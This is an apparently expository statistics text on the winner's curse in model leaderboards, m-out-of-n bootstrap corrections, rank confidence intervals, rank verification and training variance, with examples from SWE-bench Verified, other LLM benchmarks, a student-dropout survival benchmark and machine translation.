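The top score on a leaderboard is too high on average, even though each model's score on a random test set is unbiased, because a model is more likely to come first on a test set that happens to suit it. This upward bias is called the winner's curse. If the models are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, the top score exceeds the true score by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two models, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. Scores on a shared test set tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the excess. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces it by about 30%.

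If the forest and Neural-MTLR were equally good and their errors were independent, the published intervals for the Brier score imply that one would lead the other by about 0.002 on average, which is more than the forest's lead of 0.0013. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average lead would be about 0.001, and the forest's lead would still be unremarkable.

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse on leaderboards for language models and point out that it affects every position. Among equally good models, scores near the top of the group are too high and scores near the bottom are too low. Their correction for the score at rank k works like this:

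1. Draw m of the n tasks with replacement, score every model on them, and find the model that ranks k-th.
2. Take that model's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on the full test set.
3. Repeat many times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/n).

As a formula,

correction at rank k = √(m/n) × average of (resample score − full-test score) for the model ranked k-th in each resample

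Researchers treat each model's score on the full test set as its true score, so they can measure how much the winner of a resample benefits from a favorable draw. The last step is necessary because a smaller resample is noisier and exaggerates this benefit. Researchers calculate the correction for a rank rather than for a particular model, and subtract it from the score at that rank.

Drawing fewer than n tasks matters here for the same reason as before. With full-size resamples, a model that was lucky on the original test carries its lead over equally good models into the resamples. The models then look less closely matched than they are, and the bootstrap underestimates how much the winner's score is inflated.

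Xu and colleagues simulate two models with true solve rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. On tests of 500 tasks, the winner's score averaged 51.51%, while its true solve rate averaged 50.28%. The worse model won 43.4% of the time. The correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.23 points to 0.22.

### The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 public code repositories. This benchmark has lost much of its value as a measure of ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks (about 82) had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce details of some tasks or their published solutions,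 so the models' training data probably included them. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The leaderboard is still a useful statistical example because it has many entries with close scores and a public record of which tasks each entry solved.

Xu and colleagues analyzed a snapshot from February 27, 2026, with 173 entries, each a language model together with the agent software that runs it. For each resample, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks (500^0.9, rounded down).

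| Entry | Score | Rank-1 share | 80% rank interval | Correction, in points | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 30.5% | 1–6 | 0.90 | 78.3% |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 29.0% | 1–6 | 0.90 | 78.3% |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 26.4% | 1–7 | 0.60 | 78.2% |
| live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | under 10% | 2–13 | 0.69 | 76.7% |

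The two leaders use the same language model with different agent software. Each solved 396 tasks, two more than the third entry, on a benchmark with at least about 80 flawed tasks. The correction shrinks the leaders' advantage over the third entry from 0.4 points to 0.1. The correction for rank 1 alone is 1.12 points, but Xu and colleagues average it with the correction for rank 2 because the leaders are tied.

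They also compare the correction with the benchmark's history. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were under 0.9 points. They conclude that anyone who claims a new record should lead by more than the estimated inflation. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is not a test, because the previous record was inflated too and whether a new one is a real improvement depends on the standard error of the paired gap. If two entries disagree on 10% of the tasks, that standard error is about 1.4 points, so even a one-point lead would not be convincing.

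### Grouping models into tiers

The rank probability matrix for this leaderboard has 173 rows and 173 columns, which is more than most readers can use, so Xu and colleagues summarize it by sorting the entries into tiers. They start with the leader and go down the leaderboard, adding each entry whose rank interval shares at least one rank with the interval of every entry already in the tier. The first entry that doesn't fit starts a new tier. Entries with equal scores always go in the same tier.

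The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has 15 tiers, and the top tier has 13 entries. The leaders' intervals end at rank 6, so the top tier includes every entry above the first one whose interval starts at rank 7 or worse. For example, the two entries tied for ninth place have intervals of 5 to 21 and belong to the top tier. The tasks are not enough to determine the order of entries within a tier, but this is not evidence that those entries are equally good.

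The size of a tier depends on the level of the intervals:

| Level of the rank intervals | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the top tier | 13 | 15 | 24 | 29 |

Xu and colleagues use 80% intervals by default, rather than the usual 95%. Their smaller resamples partly make up for the lower level. Drawing 268 tasks instead of 500 makes the scores scatter 37% more widely, so for a gap between two models, an 80% interval from these resamples is about as wide as a 92% interval from the ordinary bootstrap. These levels describe the resamples and don't guarantee that the intervals contain the true ranks that often.

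The choice of resampling scheme also affects the tiers. Tasks from one repository share a codebase, so they may not be independent. Xu and colleagues compared three schemes:

| Scheme | Correction at rank 1, in points | Entries in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all 500 tasks together | 1.12 | 13 |
| Draw a fixed number of tasks from each repository | 1.20 | 12 |
| Shift all tasks in a repository together at random | 1.16 | 4 |

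The correction hardly changes, but under the last scheme the top tier shrinks to four entries, and the third-placed entry gets the largest rank-1 share, 33.8%. Treating repositories as clusters makes the ranking look more certain, which is surprising because clustering usually does the opposite. This may partly be because the scheme works at the scale of the full 500 tasks, while the other two draw 268, so its scores scatter less. The scheme also depends on only 12 repositories. Xu and colleagues treat it as a stress test, and its top tier of four is not a better estimate than a top tier of 13.

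### Results on other leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The corrections at rank 1 range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed one point on seven benchmarks. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in the top tier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
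| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. The correction for WildBench is small, but two models still share its top tier, so a small correction doesn't imply a clear winner.

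These figures come from old snapshots, and the leaders have often changed since. On SWE-bench Pro, also among the 14, the top score in the March 2026 snapshot was 44.3%. In a later post, OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### How well the correction works

To check the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models on one half and rescored the winner on the other, which had no influence on the choice. The winner's score was 2.38 points lower on the second half, averaged over the 14 benchmarks. The correction, computed from the first half alone, reduced this average error to 0.73 points. Both errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because halving the number of tasks multiplies the inflation by about 1.4.

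Results varied considerably around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner scored 7.83 points lower on the second half, and the correction removed only 4.61 points of that gap. The correction increased the error on two benchmarks: Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks, where an overstatement of 0.22 points became an understatement of 0.41, and the pooled LiveBench tasks. Both have clear leaders, with rank-1 shares of 94.3% and 99.0% on the full benchmarks, so there was little inflation from luck to correct.

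Xu and colleagues compared four corrections on simulated leaderboards, where the true scores are known. They fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench Verified results and used it to generate 100 leaderboards with 173 entries each. The typical error in the last column is the root mean squared error, which also counts errors that cancel out in the average.

| Correction | Average overstatement of the winner, in points | Typical error, in points |
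|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Splitting the tasks into halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinking all scores toward the average | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The m-out-of-n bootstrap removes about 85% of the winner's curse, compared with 68% for the ordinary bootstrap. But the two methods differ little in typical error, and most of the benefit comes from correcting the score at all. A corrected score is still usually off by about a point and a half, because no correction can determine how much luck affected a particular winner's score.

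These experiments are better evidence for the method than the accompanying theorem is. Xu and colleagues prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias if models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and fixed gaps between the groups. They call this "a deliberate modeling idealization", since different models rarely have identical ability. The assumption rules out exactly the gaps at which drawing fewer units fails. The proof also needs m/n to approach zero, which happens extremely slowly with an exponent of 0.9. At the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, m/n is 0.54, so the luck in the original scores is still about 73% as large as the resampling noise. Reducing m/n to 0.1 would take ten billion tasks.

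A smaller exponent would reduce the effect of luck more but make real gaps harder to detect. In another simulation, Xu and colleagues compared two models with true solve rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model's rank-1 share averaged 96.9% when they drew 268 tasks and 80.8% when they drew 41, although it would come first on about 99.9% of fresh tests. The correction also subtracted too much from the winner's score, averaging 0.18 points with 268 tasks and 0.82 with 41, when the true inflation was less than 0.01 points.

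They also measured how the exponent affects the accuracy of corrected scores. When the models' true scores spanned two standard errors, every exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 gave errors within 8% of the lowest. When the scores spanned 15 standard errors, exponents of 0.7 or more gave the lowest errors. With 100 exactly equal models, the errors at 0.9 were about 50% larger than at the best exponent. Together, these results support 0.9 as a reasonable default for correcting scores on most leaderboards. They don't show that 0.9 is best for rank-1 shares, because the comparison measured only errors in scores.

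Adding tasks reduces the winner's curse without any of these choices, but many more tasks are needed. If the top models are tied, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

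## Formal tests and confidence intervals for ranks

A rank confidence interval is a range of ranks built to contain a model's true rank with a stated long-run frequency, such as 95%. Unlike a bootstrap rank interval, it keeps that frequency when models are tied or nearly tied. Researchers build it by testing pairs of models and counting the results.

### The counting rule

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, define the true rank of an item as one plus the number of items whose true value is higher. Nobody can observe the true scores of models, but tests can show that some models are better than a given model and that others are worse. If there are M models and rank 1 is best, the interval for that model runs

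from 1 + B to M − W

where B is the number of models that the tests show to be better and W is the number that they show to be worse.

In the dropout benchmark, four models have published intervals for concordance. Suppose tests show that the random survival forest is better than the Cox model, and show nothing else:

| Model | B | W | Rank confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survival forest | 0 | 1 | 1–3 |
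| DeepSurv | 0 | 0 | 1–4 |
| Neural-MTLR | 0 | 0 | 1–4 |
| Cox model | 1 | 0 | 2–4 |

These are ranks among the four models only.

Papers number ranks from best to worst or from worst to best, and some do both. Mogstad and colleagues put the best item at 1. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives the best model the highest number in its text but 1 in a table of chatbots, and Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU paper also mixes the two directions. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), which describes software for rank intervals, defines ranks both ways. An interval of 1 to 3 among 44 models can therefore mean the top three places or the bottom three.

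### Holm's correction

A single false alarm can push the true rank out of the interval, and the risk grows with the number of tests. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm in a family of K tests to a chosen level α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, until the last faces α itself.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the tests before it count as significant.

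The procedure works however the tests depend on each other, which matters because all the tests of one model use that model's scores. For a 95% rank interval, Neuhof and Benjamini allow a 2.5% chance of error for the models that might be better and 2.5% for those that might be worse.

The published score intervals give rough p-values for the forest's leads on concordance. They depend on the correlation between the models' errors, which da Silva and colleagues did not report:

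| Rival | Forest's lead | One-sided p-value, independent errors | One-sided p-value, correlation of 0.5 | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.0223 | 0.0025 | 0.00004 | 0.0083 |
| Neural-MTLR | 0.0166 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| DeepSurv | 0.0116 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

If the errors are independent, only the forest's lead over the Cox model passes the test. This result gives the intervals in the first table. Without the correction, the lead over Neural-MTLR would also pass, and the forest's interval would shrink to 1–2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, all three of the forest's leads pass and its interval contains only rank 1.

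### Coverage for one model or for all

An interval with marginal coverage contains the true rank of one model, named in advance, at least 95% of the time. Simultaneous coverage is stronger and requires the intervals for all the models to contain their true ranks together at least 95% of the time. Researchers can get it by applying Holm's correction to all the tests at once. Four models need 12 one-sided tests, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to be significant.

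With a correlation of 0.5, the dropout models would have these intervals:

| Model | Marginal | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Random survival forest | 1 | 1–2 |
| DeepSurv | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Neural-MTLR | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Cox model | 2–4 | 2–4 |

The marginal column allows only rank 1 for the forest but also includes rank 1 for DeepSurv, because the two intervals compare the same p-value of 0.017 with different thresholds. It is the largest of the three p-values in the forest's family, where its threshold is 0.025, and the smallest in DeepSurv's family, where its threshold is 0.0083. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that someone who picks the leader after seeing the scores can't rely on marginal coverage, because the guarantee is for a model chosen beforehand.

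Mogstad and colleagues replace Holm's thresholds with bootstrap thresholds, which can give shorter intervals by using the correlations between the tests. In each joint draw, the researcher takes the resampled gap between the model and each rival, subtracts the observed gap, divides by the gap's standard error, and keeps the largest absolute value. Each observed gap then gets an interval that extends c standard errors on either side, where c is the 95th percentile of these largest values. In large samples, the intervals simultaneously contain all the true gaps about 95% of the time. The researcher counts how many intervals lie entirely above zero and how many lie entirely below. Da Silva and colleagues could use their stored predictions to do this for concordance.

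Mogstad and colleagues also compared their method with one that builds rank intervals from a separate interval for each score. The second method generally gave much wider rank intervals in their simulations, for the same reason that checking whether two models' score intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them.

### Why bootstrap rank intervals lack this guarantee

The bootstrap is fine for estimating the spread of a gap, but percentiles of the resampled ranks make unreliable confidence intervals. Mogstad and colleagues prove that with more than two items, these intervals aren't guaranteed to reach their stated coverage, and that with ties, their coverage falls toward zero as the number of items grows.

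Suppose 1,000 models are exactly equal, so all have a true rank of 1 under the definition above. A 95% bootstrap rank interval contains rank 1 only if the model came first in at least 2.5% of resamples. The rank-1 shares add up to 100%, so at most 40 models can reach 2.5%, and at least 960 of the 1,000 intervals exclude the true rank.

Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025), in *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, measured the problem for small competitions. They simulated five or ten algorithms on 20 or 40 test cases. Each score was the sum of a difficulty shared by all the algorithms on that case, drawn from a skewed distribution, and the algorithm's own random error. When all the algorithms were equally good, Foucart and colleagues counted a false alarm if any interval was narrower than the full range of ranks:

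| Method | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap rank intervals, five algorithms | about 30% |
| Bootstrap rank intervals, ten algorithms | over 90% |
| Analysis of variance on ranks, then Tukey's test for pairs | under 1% |
| Iman-Davenport test, then Nemenyi's or Wilcoxon's test for pairs | about 3–5% |

The Iman-Davenport test checks whether the algorithms differ at all. If it detects no difference, every algorithm gets the full range of ranks. Otherwise, the counts come from the pairwise tests. Foucart and colleagues recommend Wilcoxon's signed-rank test with Holm's correction because it detected more of the real differences than Nemenyi's or Tukey's test. Wilcoxon's test assumes that the paired differences are symmetric, which was true in the simulations but may not be for real scores.

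This comparison is slightly unfair to the bootstrap because it counts an error if even one of ten intervals is too narrow, while a 95% percentile interval is built for one algorithm at a time. Foucart and colleagues also acknowledge that Wiesenfarth and colleagues offered the tested bootstrap as a check on stability, not as a replacement for the ranking.

But the bootstrap intervals also fail one at a time. In simulations with 30 models, Neuhof and Benjamini compared them with intervals from paired t-tests and Holm's correction, all at the 95% level. Width is a percentage of the full range of ranks:

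| Scores per model | Ties | Width, tests | Width, bootstrap | Coverage, tests | Coverage, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 100% | 96% |
| 10 | yes | 57% | 31% | 99% | 57% |
| 200 | no | 9% | 5% | 100% | 99% |
| 200 | yes | 33% | 25% | 99% | 57% |

These rows are for the noisiest simulated scores, with uncorrelated models. Without ties, the bootstrap intervals are better because they are much narrower and still contain the true rank often enough. Their coverage is 57% when models are tied, and twenty times as much data doesn't improve it. This is a strict definition of coverage, since an interval has to contain every rank that the tied models share. Exact ties between real models are rare, but the gaps may be too small to detect with the test set, and nobody knows beforehand which rows of the table apply.

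The guarantee makes the intervals wider, by an amount that varies a lot. Neuhof and Benjamini built intervals for 45 chatbots on Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers. About half were identical to the site's own rank ranges, and most of the others were wider by one to three places. Mogstad and colleagues got narrow intervals for the 50 most populous local areas in the United States, ranked by children's chances of moving up the income scale. When they included all the areas, the ranking became much less informative.

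Computing time is hardly a reason to choose one method over the other, because 44 models form only 946 pairs and a paired t-test on stored scores is almost instant.

A rank confidence interval, like a bootstrap rank interval, doesn't distinguish among the ranks it contains, so it is less informative about a leader than a rank-1 share. But the tests used to construct it show which rivals are better or worse than a given model, which a bootstrap rank interval doesn't.

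### Verifying only the winner

Readers often care only whether the leader is really the best, which can be tested more simply. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that in many settings an ordinary two-sided test between the leader and the runner-up is enough, however many other competitors there are.

Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in 2016. Donald Trump had about 276 supporters and Ted Cruz 214, ahead of Marco Rubio and the other candidates. If Trump and Cruz were tied, each of their 490 combined supporters would be equally likely to back either one, so the observed split has a two-sided p-value of 0.006. This verifies Trump as the leader of all the candidates at the 5% level. The same test puts his support at least 7.5% above Cruz's, in relative terms. A researcher can then compare second place with third, third with fourth, and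 so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. In this poll, the procedure verifies the first four places.

It seems odd that the other candidates need no correction. There are two parts to the explanation:

1. To say that A is the best, a researcher must reject "B is at least as good" for every rival B. If A isn't the best, at least one of those hypotheses is true, and a valid test rejects it no more than 5% of the time. Requiring every test to succeed can only make a false claim less likely.
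2. The researcher chose A because it won, so the test against the runner-up has to be two-sided, just as when there are only two models.

According to *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), a one-sided test is enough to conclude that the winner of a two-model comparison is at least as good as its rival, because that conclusion can't be wrong when the two are equal. At the 5% level, this claim therefore needs a rank-1 share of only 95%, instead of the 97.5% needed to claim that the winner is better.

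The runner-up test relies on a symmetry condition, which for normally distributed scores means that every competitor has the same variance and every pair the same correlation. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example that violates this condition. Four of five competitors have very precise scores, and the fifth is truly the best by a small margin but has a very noisy score. When this noisy competitor places fourth, the runner-up test gives a p-value of 0.000000002, while the paper's corrected test, which also checks the lower-placed competitors, gives 0.42. At the 5% level, the runner-up test verifies a false winner at least 34.4% of the time in this example.

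When models share a test set, the gaps between them can easily have different standard errors, so the runner-up may not be the hardest model to distinguish from the leader. Suppose A leads B by one point and C by three. A and B are versions of the same model and agree on nearly every question, so the standard error of their gap is only 0.4 points. C is a different kind of model, and the standard error of its gap to A is 2 points. A is then 2.5 standard errors ahead of B but only 1.5 ahead of C, so the evidence that A is better than C is weaker, even though C has the lower score.

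Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, turns this into a general rule. Sood divides each of the winner's leads by its standard error and runs a two-sided test against the rival with the smallest result. If the test is significant, the winner is verified, whatever the correlations. At the 5% level, that lead must always exceed 1.96 standard errors. With ten independent, equally noisy models, Tukey's test, which compares all pairs at once, would require about 3.16. Sood's rule assumes normal scores and known variances and correlations, which is reasonable with thousands of units but not with 15 sleepers.

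On concordance, the forest's smallest standardized lead is over DeepSurv. If the errors are independent, this lead is 1.5 standard errors, too small to verify the forest as the best of the four models. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.1 standard errors, which is large enough, although the simultaneous interval for the forest's rank is still 1–2. On the integrated Brier score, the forest could not be verified as the best even with a correlation of 0.8, because its lead over Neural-MTLR would be only about one standard error.

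### Margins of indifference

A verified lead can still be too small to matter. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower end of the 95% interval for the forest's lead over DeepSurv is about 0.001 on the concordance scale. To rule out trivial leads, researchers can set an indifference margin δ and test whether a gap exceeds δ instead of zero. Sood's method has a version that tests against δ, and the counting rule stays the same.

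Neuhof and Benjamini tried a margin of two percentage points on MMLU. Their pooled analysis of individual answers had given every model a single rank without the margin, but the rank intervals overlapped with it. They advise choosing the margin either in advance, from knowledge of the application, or using separate data.

Overlapping intervals don't show that models are equal, with or without a margin. Wiesenfarth and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant difference may just mean too few test cases. A test set with five questions would give every model the full range of ranks, but that wouldn't show that the models are equally good. Foucart and colleagues are also mistaken when they write that all algorithms with 1 in their interval are "reasonably likely" to be the best. An interval that contains rank 1 means only that the tests didn't rule that model out as the best. If ten intervals contain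 rank 1 and only one model is best, most of those ten models are not the best.

Two models can be called practically equal only if the whole confidence interval for their gap lies within the margin. The forest's advantage over Neural-MTLR on the Brier score has a 95% interval from about −0.004 to 0.006, assuming the two models' errors are independent. On that assumption, the models are equivalent for someone who ignores differences below 0.01, but if a difference of 0.002 matters, the data can't show that they are equivalent or that either one is better.

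### Predicting the rank on a new task

Leaderboards often average over many tasks, but a user may want to know how a model will rank on the next one. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini separate this from uncertainty about ranks on tasks already tested. Their method has two levels:

1. For each task, build a rank confidence interval for every model, with error rate a.
2. For each model, sort the lower ends of its intervals from all N tasks, and take the one in position (N + 1)b/2, rounded down.
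3. Sort the upper ends in the same way, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − b/2), rounded up.

The result is a prediction interval that contains the model's true rank on the new task with probability at least 1 − (a + b), if that task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. More data on each task narrows the confidence intervals. Adding tasks may not narrow the prediction interval, because the rank of a model that is first on some tasks and tenth on others will still vary on new ones. In the simulations, increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 60 hardly changed the prediction interval's width.

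The method was applied to TabArena, a benchmark of prediction methods for tabular data, using 44 models and 51 datasets. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, each model's prediction interval runs from the 13th-smallest lower end to the 39th-smallest upper end of its rank intervals across the datasets. The leaderboard's score, based on pairwise wins, places one version of the nearest-neighbor method above five other models, but the prediction intervals put all versions of it at the bottom. Two of the top models, RealMLP and CatBoost, have identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CatBoost's rank is uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's is precise on some, especially those with numeric targets, and uncertain on others.

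These settings guarantee only 45% coverage. The guarantee is conservative, since actual coverage in simulations with the same b was between 69% and 99%. With 51 datasets, setting b to 0.05 would guarantee 90% coverage. Each model's interval would then run from the best rank in any of its per-dataset intervals to the worst, which for many models would probably be too wide to be useful.

Neuhof and Benjamini built prediction intervals for the 15 language models on MMLU using 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten. For every model, the interval contained the rank confidence intervals of at least 45% of the new subjects, the level the method was designed to reach. Ten subjects are too few for a strong check.

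TabArena's results include some training variance, because each score comes from a model retrained on a different part of the dataset. Those parts overlap, so the scores are not independent, and t-tests that treat them as independent probably make the intervals too narrow. The MMLU intervals and the dropout benchmark's calculations include no training variance. Even a verified lead on concordance in the dropout benchmark would therefore apply only to the one forest that was fitted.

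## What is missing when the models are not retrained

If da Silva and colleagues ran their code again with another random seed, the forest would grow different trees and DeepSurv would start from different weights. Both models' concordances on the same 9,778 test enrollments would probably change slightly. A frozen-model bootstrap does not measure this variation because it reuses the predictions from one training run.

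### The four parts of a score

A training procedure is everything that turns data into a model, including the algorithm, the tuning and the size of the training set. One can write the score of a trained model on a test set as a sum:

observed score = procedure average + training effect + test-sampling effect + interaction

An invented example shows what the parts mean:

| Part | Meaning | Value |
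|---|---|---|
| Procedure average | Average over all the models the procedure could produce and all the units in the population | 70.0% |
| Training effect | How much better this model is, over the whole population, than the procedure's average model | +1.0 |
| Test-sampling effect | How much easier these test units are than the population, for the procedure's models in general | +2.0 |
| Interaction | How well these test units happen to suit this particular model | −0.5 |
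| Observed score | | 72.5% |

Suppose a researcher trains k models with the same procedure, scores them all on the same n units and averages the scores. The variance of that average is

T/k + U/n + W/(kn)

where T is the training variance, U is the variance in how hard the units are for the procedure's models in general, and W is the variance of the interaction on single units. With one training run, this becomes T + (U + W)/n.

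A frozen-model bootstrap estimates (U + W)/n but misses T. The training effect raises or lowers the model's average over the whole population, so redrawing units cannot reveal it. A larger test set shrinks U/n and W/n but leaves T unchanged.

The gap between two models has the same four parts. Joint draws cancel much of the test-sampling effect but much less of the training effects. Two models may both benefit from the same good training sample, but lucky starting weights for DeepSurv do not help the forest.

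### A trained model or a way of training

Leaving out retraining is harmless if the claim is about one fixed model. A university that downloads the stored forest and uses it unchanged also keeps the effect of that particular training run. If a lucky run made the forest better than most of its kind, the university benefits. The university only needs to know how the forest's score would change with other students.

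A university that trains its own forest, or retrains one every year, will get a different training effect each time, so it needs to know how each procedure performs on average across training runs. Running each procedure once gives only one observation of that average, and resampling the test set ten thousand times does not add another.

"Random survival forest" can mean either the stored file or the method that produced it, so a claim about one is easily mistaken for a claim about the other.

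### How far the forest's share could fall

The forest's concordance is 0.0116 higher than DeepSurv's. If the sampling errors are independent, this difference has a standard error of about 0.0078, so the forest would rank above DeepSurv in about 93% of bootstrap resamples.

Now suppose that retraining would move each model's true concordance with a standard deviation of 0.005. This figure is an assumption, because the benchmark reports only one run of each model. The variance of the gap becomes 0.0078² + 2 × 0.005², its square root is 0.0105, and the share falls to Φ(0.0116/0.0105), or about 86%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed values, and for sampling errors with a correlation of 0.5:

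| Assumed training standard deviation per model | Share, independent sampling errors | Share, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 98% |
| 0.0025 | 91% | 96% |
| 0.005 | 86% | 90% |
| 0.010 | 76% | 78% |

The last column shows how much training variance reduces the benefit of pairing. With a training standard deviation of 0.005, the forest's lead falls from 2.1 standard errors to 1.3, which is no longer enough to confirm that the forest is the best of the four models.

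All these shares still center on the observed gap of 0.0116, and that center may be wrong too. Under the same assumption, training luck gives the gap between the two models a standard deviation of 0.0071. If the forest's run was lucky and DeepSurv's unlucky, by one such standard deviation in total, the average gap between the procedures is only about 0.0045. The forest is more likely to have had good luck than bad because it ranked first, an effect known as the winner's curse.

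Retraining the models reduces the effect of training luck, whereas a wider interval only allows for it. Averaging over ten independent runs of each model would cut the training part of the gap's standard error from 0.0071 to 0.0022 and move the interval's center toward the true difference between the procedures.

The size of the training variance here is unknown. A forest averages many trees, so changing only the seed would probably change it little. Tuning could matter more. Da Silva and colleagues tried 24 settings for the forest and kept the one with the lowest integrated Brier score on a fifth of the training enrollments. Using a different fifth might have led to a different choice. The tuning also ignored concordance, so the chosen forest's concordance is partly a by-product of selecting on the Brier score.

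### "Conservative lower-bound" intervals

Da Silva and colleagues state that their intervals reflect only sampling variability, and that intervals based on retraining "could be substantially wider". In the appendix, however, they call their intervals "conservative lower-bound estimates of total uncertainty".

An interval that leaves out a source of variation is too narrow, which makes a lead look more secure than it is. It is reasonable to call such an interval "lower-bound" but not "conservative", because statisticians use "conservative" for intervals that are too wide.

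Even the lower bound may not hold for the gap between two models. Judging by the published numbers, the bootstrap appears to have used separate draws for each model. If so, it exaggerated the gap's sampling error, which lowers the forest's share, while leaving out training variance raises it. In the table above, a correlation of 0.5 and a training standard deviation of 0.005 give a share of 90%, matching the published figure. The published share could therefore be about right for a claim about procedures, but only because these two mistakes offset each other.

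### Why a larger test set can make matters worse

Dietterich listed four sources of variation in a comparison of learning algorithms: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and mislabeled test cases. A test on one trained model from each algorithm covers only the choice of test data and mislabeled test cases. The usual test of this kind is McNemar's, which uses only the units on which the two models disagree, like the coin-toss test in the 100-question example. Dietterich warned that researchers should use it only if they believe that the choice of training data and randomness inside the algorithm add little variation.

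In Dietterich's experiments, McNemar's test nevertheless had an acceptable rate of false alarms, and he recommended it for algorithms that a researcher can run only once. The test probably worked because his datasets were small, so the noise from the test set was large compared with the effects of training.

The balance changes as test sets grow. Suppose two procedures are equally good on average, and each again has an assumed training standard deviation of 0.005. A researcher trains one model with each and runs a two-sided test at the 5% level:

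| Test enrollments | Standard error of the gap from test sampling | How often the test finds a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.0156 | 7% |
| 9,778 | 0.0078 | 15% |
| 39,000 | 0.0039 | 34% |
| 978,000 | 0.0008 | 83% |

The test result is correct for the two trained models, which do differ. It becomes a false alarm when it is taken to mean that the procedures differ. A rank-1 share has the same problem. With nearly a million test enrollments, it would usually be close to 100% for whichever procedure had the luckier run.

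### Luck with the optimizer

Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured this effect directly. Translation systems of the time combined several scores for each candidate translation, and a partly random optimizer chose the weights. Researchers usually ran it once per system. Clark and colleagues ran it 300 times for each of two Chinese–English systems and 50 times for each of two German–English systems. They also bootstrapped the test sentences for every run. All figures in this table are BLEU points:

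| System | Average score | Standard deviation from test sentences | Standard deviation from the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, baseline | 48.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Chinese–English, new | 49.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| German–English, baseline | 18.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| German–English, new | 18.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The optimizer looks like the smaller problem, but it had a large effect on significance tests. Clark and colleagues picked runs from the lower, middle and upper parts of each system's results and compared the systems with approximate randomization:

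| Runs compared | p-value, Chinese–English | p-value, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky baseline, unlucky new system | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Unlucky baseline, lucky new system | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

If these p-values are two-sided, the German–English results correspond to rank-1 shares for the leader of about 53%, 94% and 99.9%. The shares differ only because of randomness in the optimizer, since the systems, training text and test sentences were the same each time.

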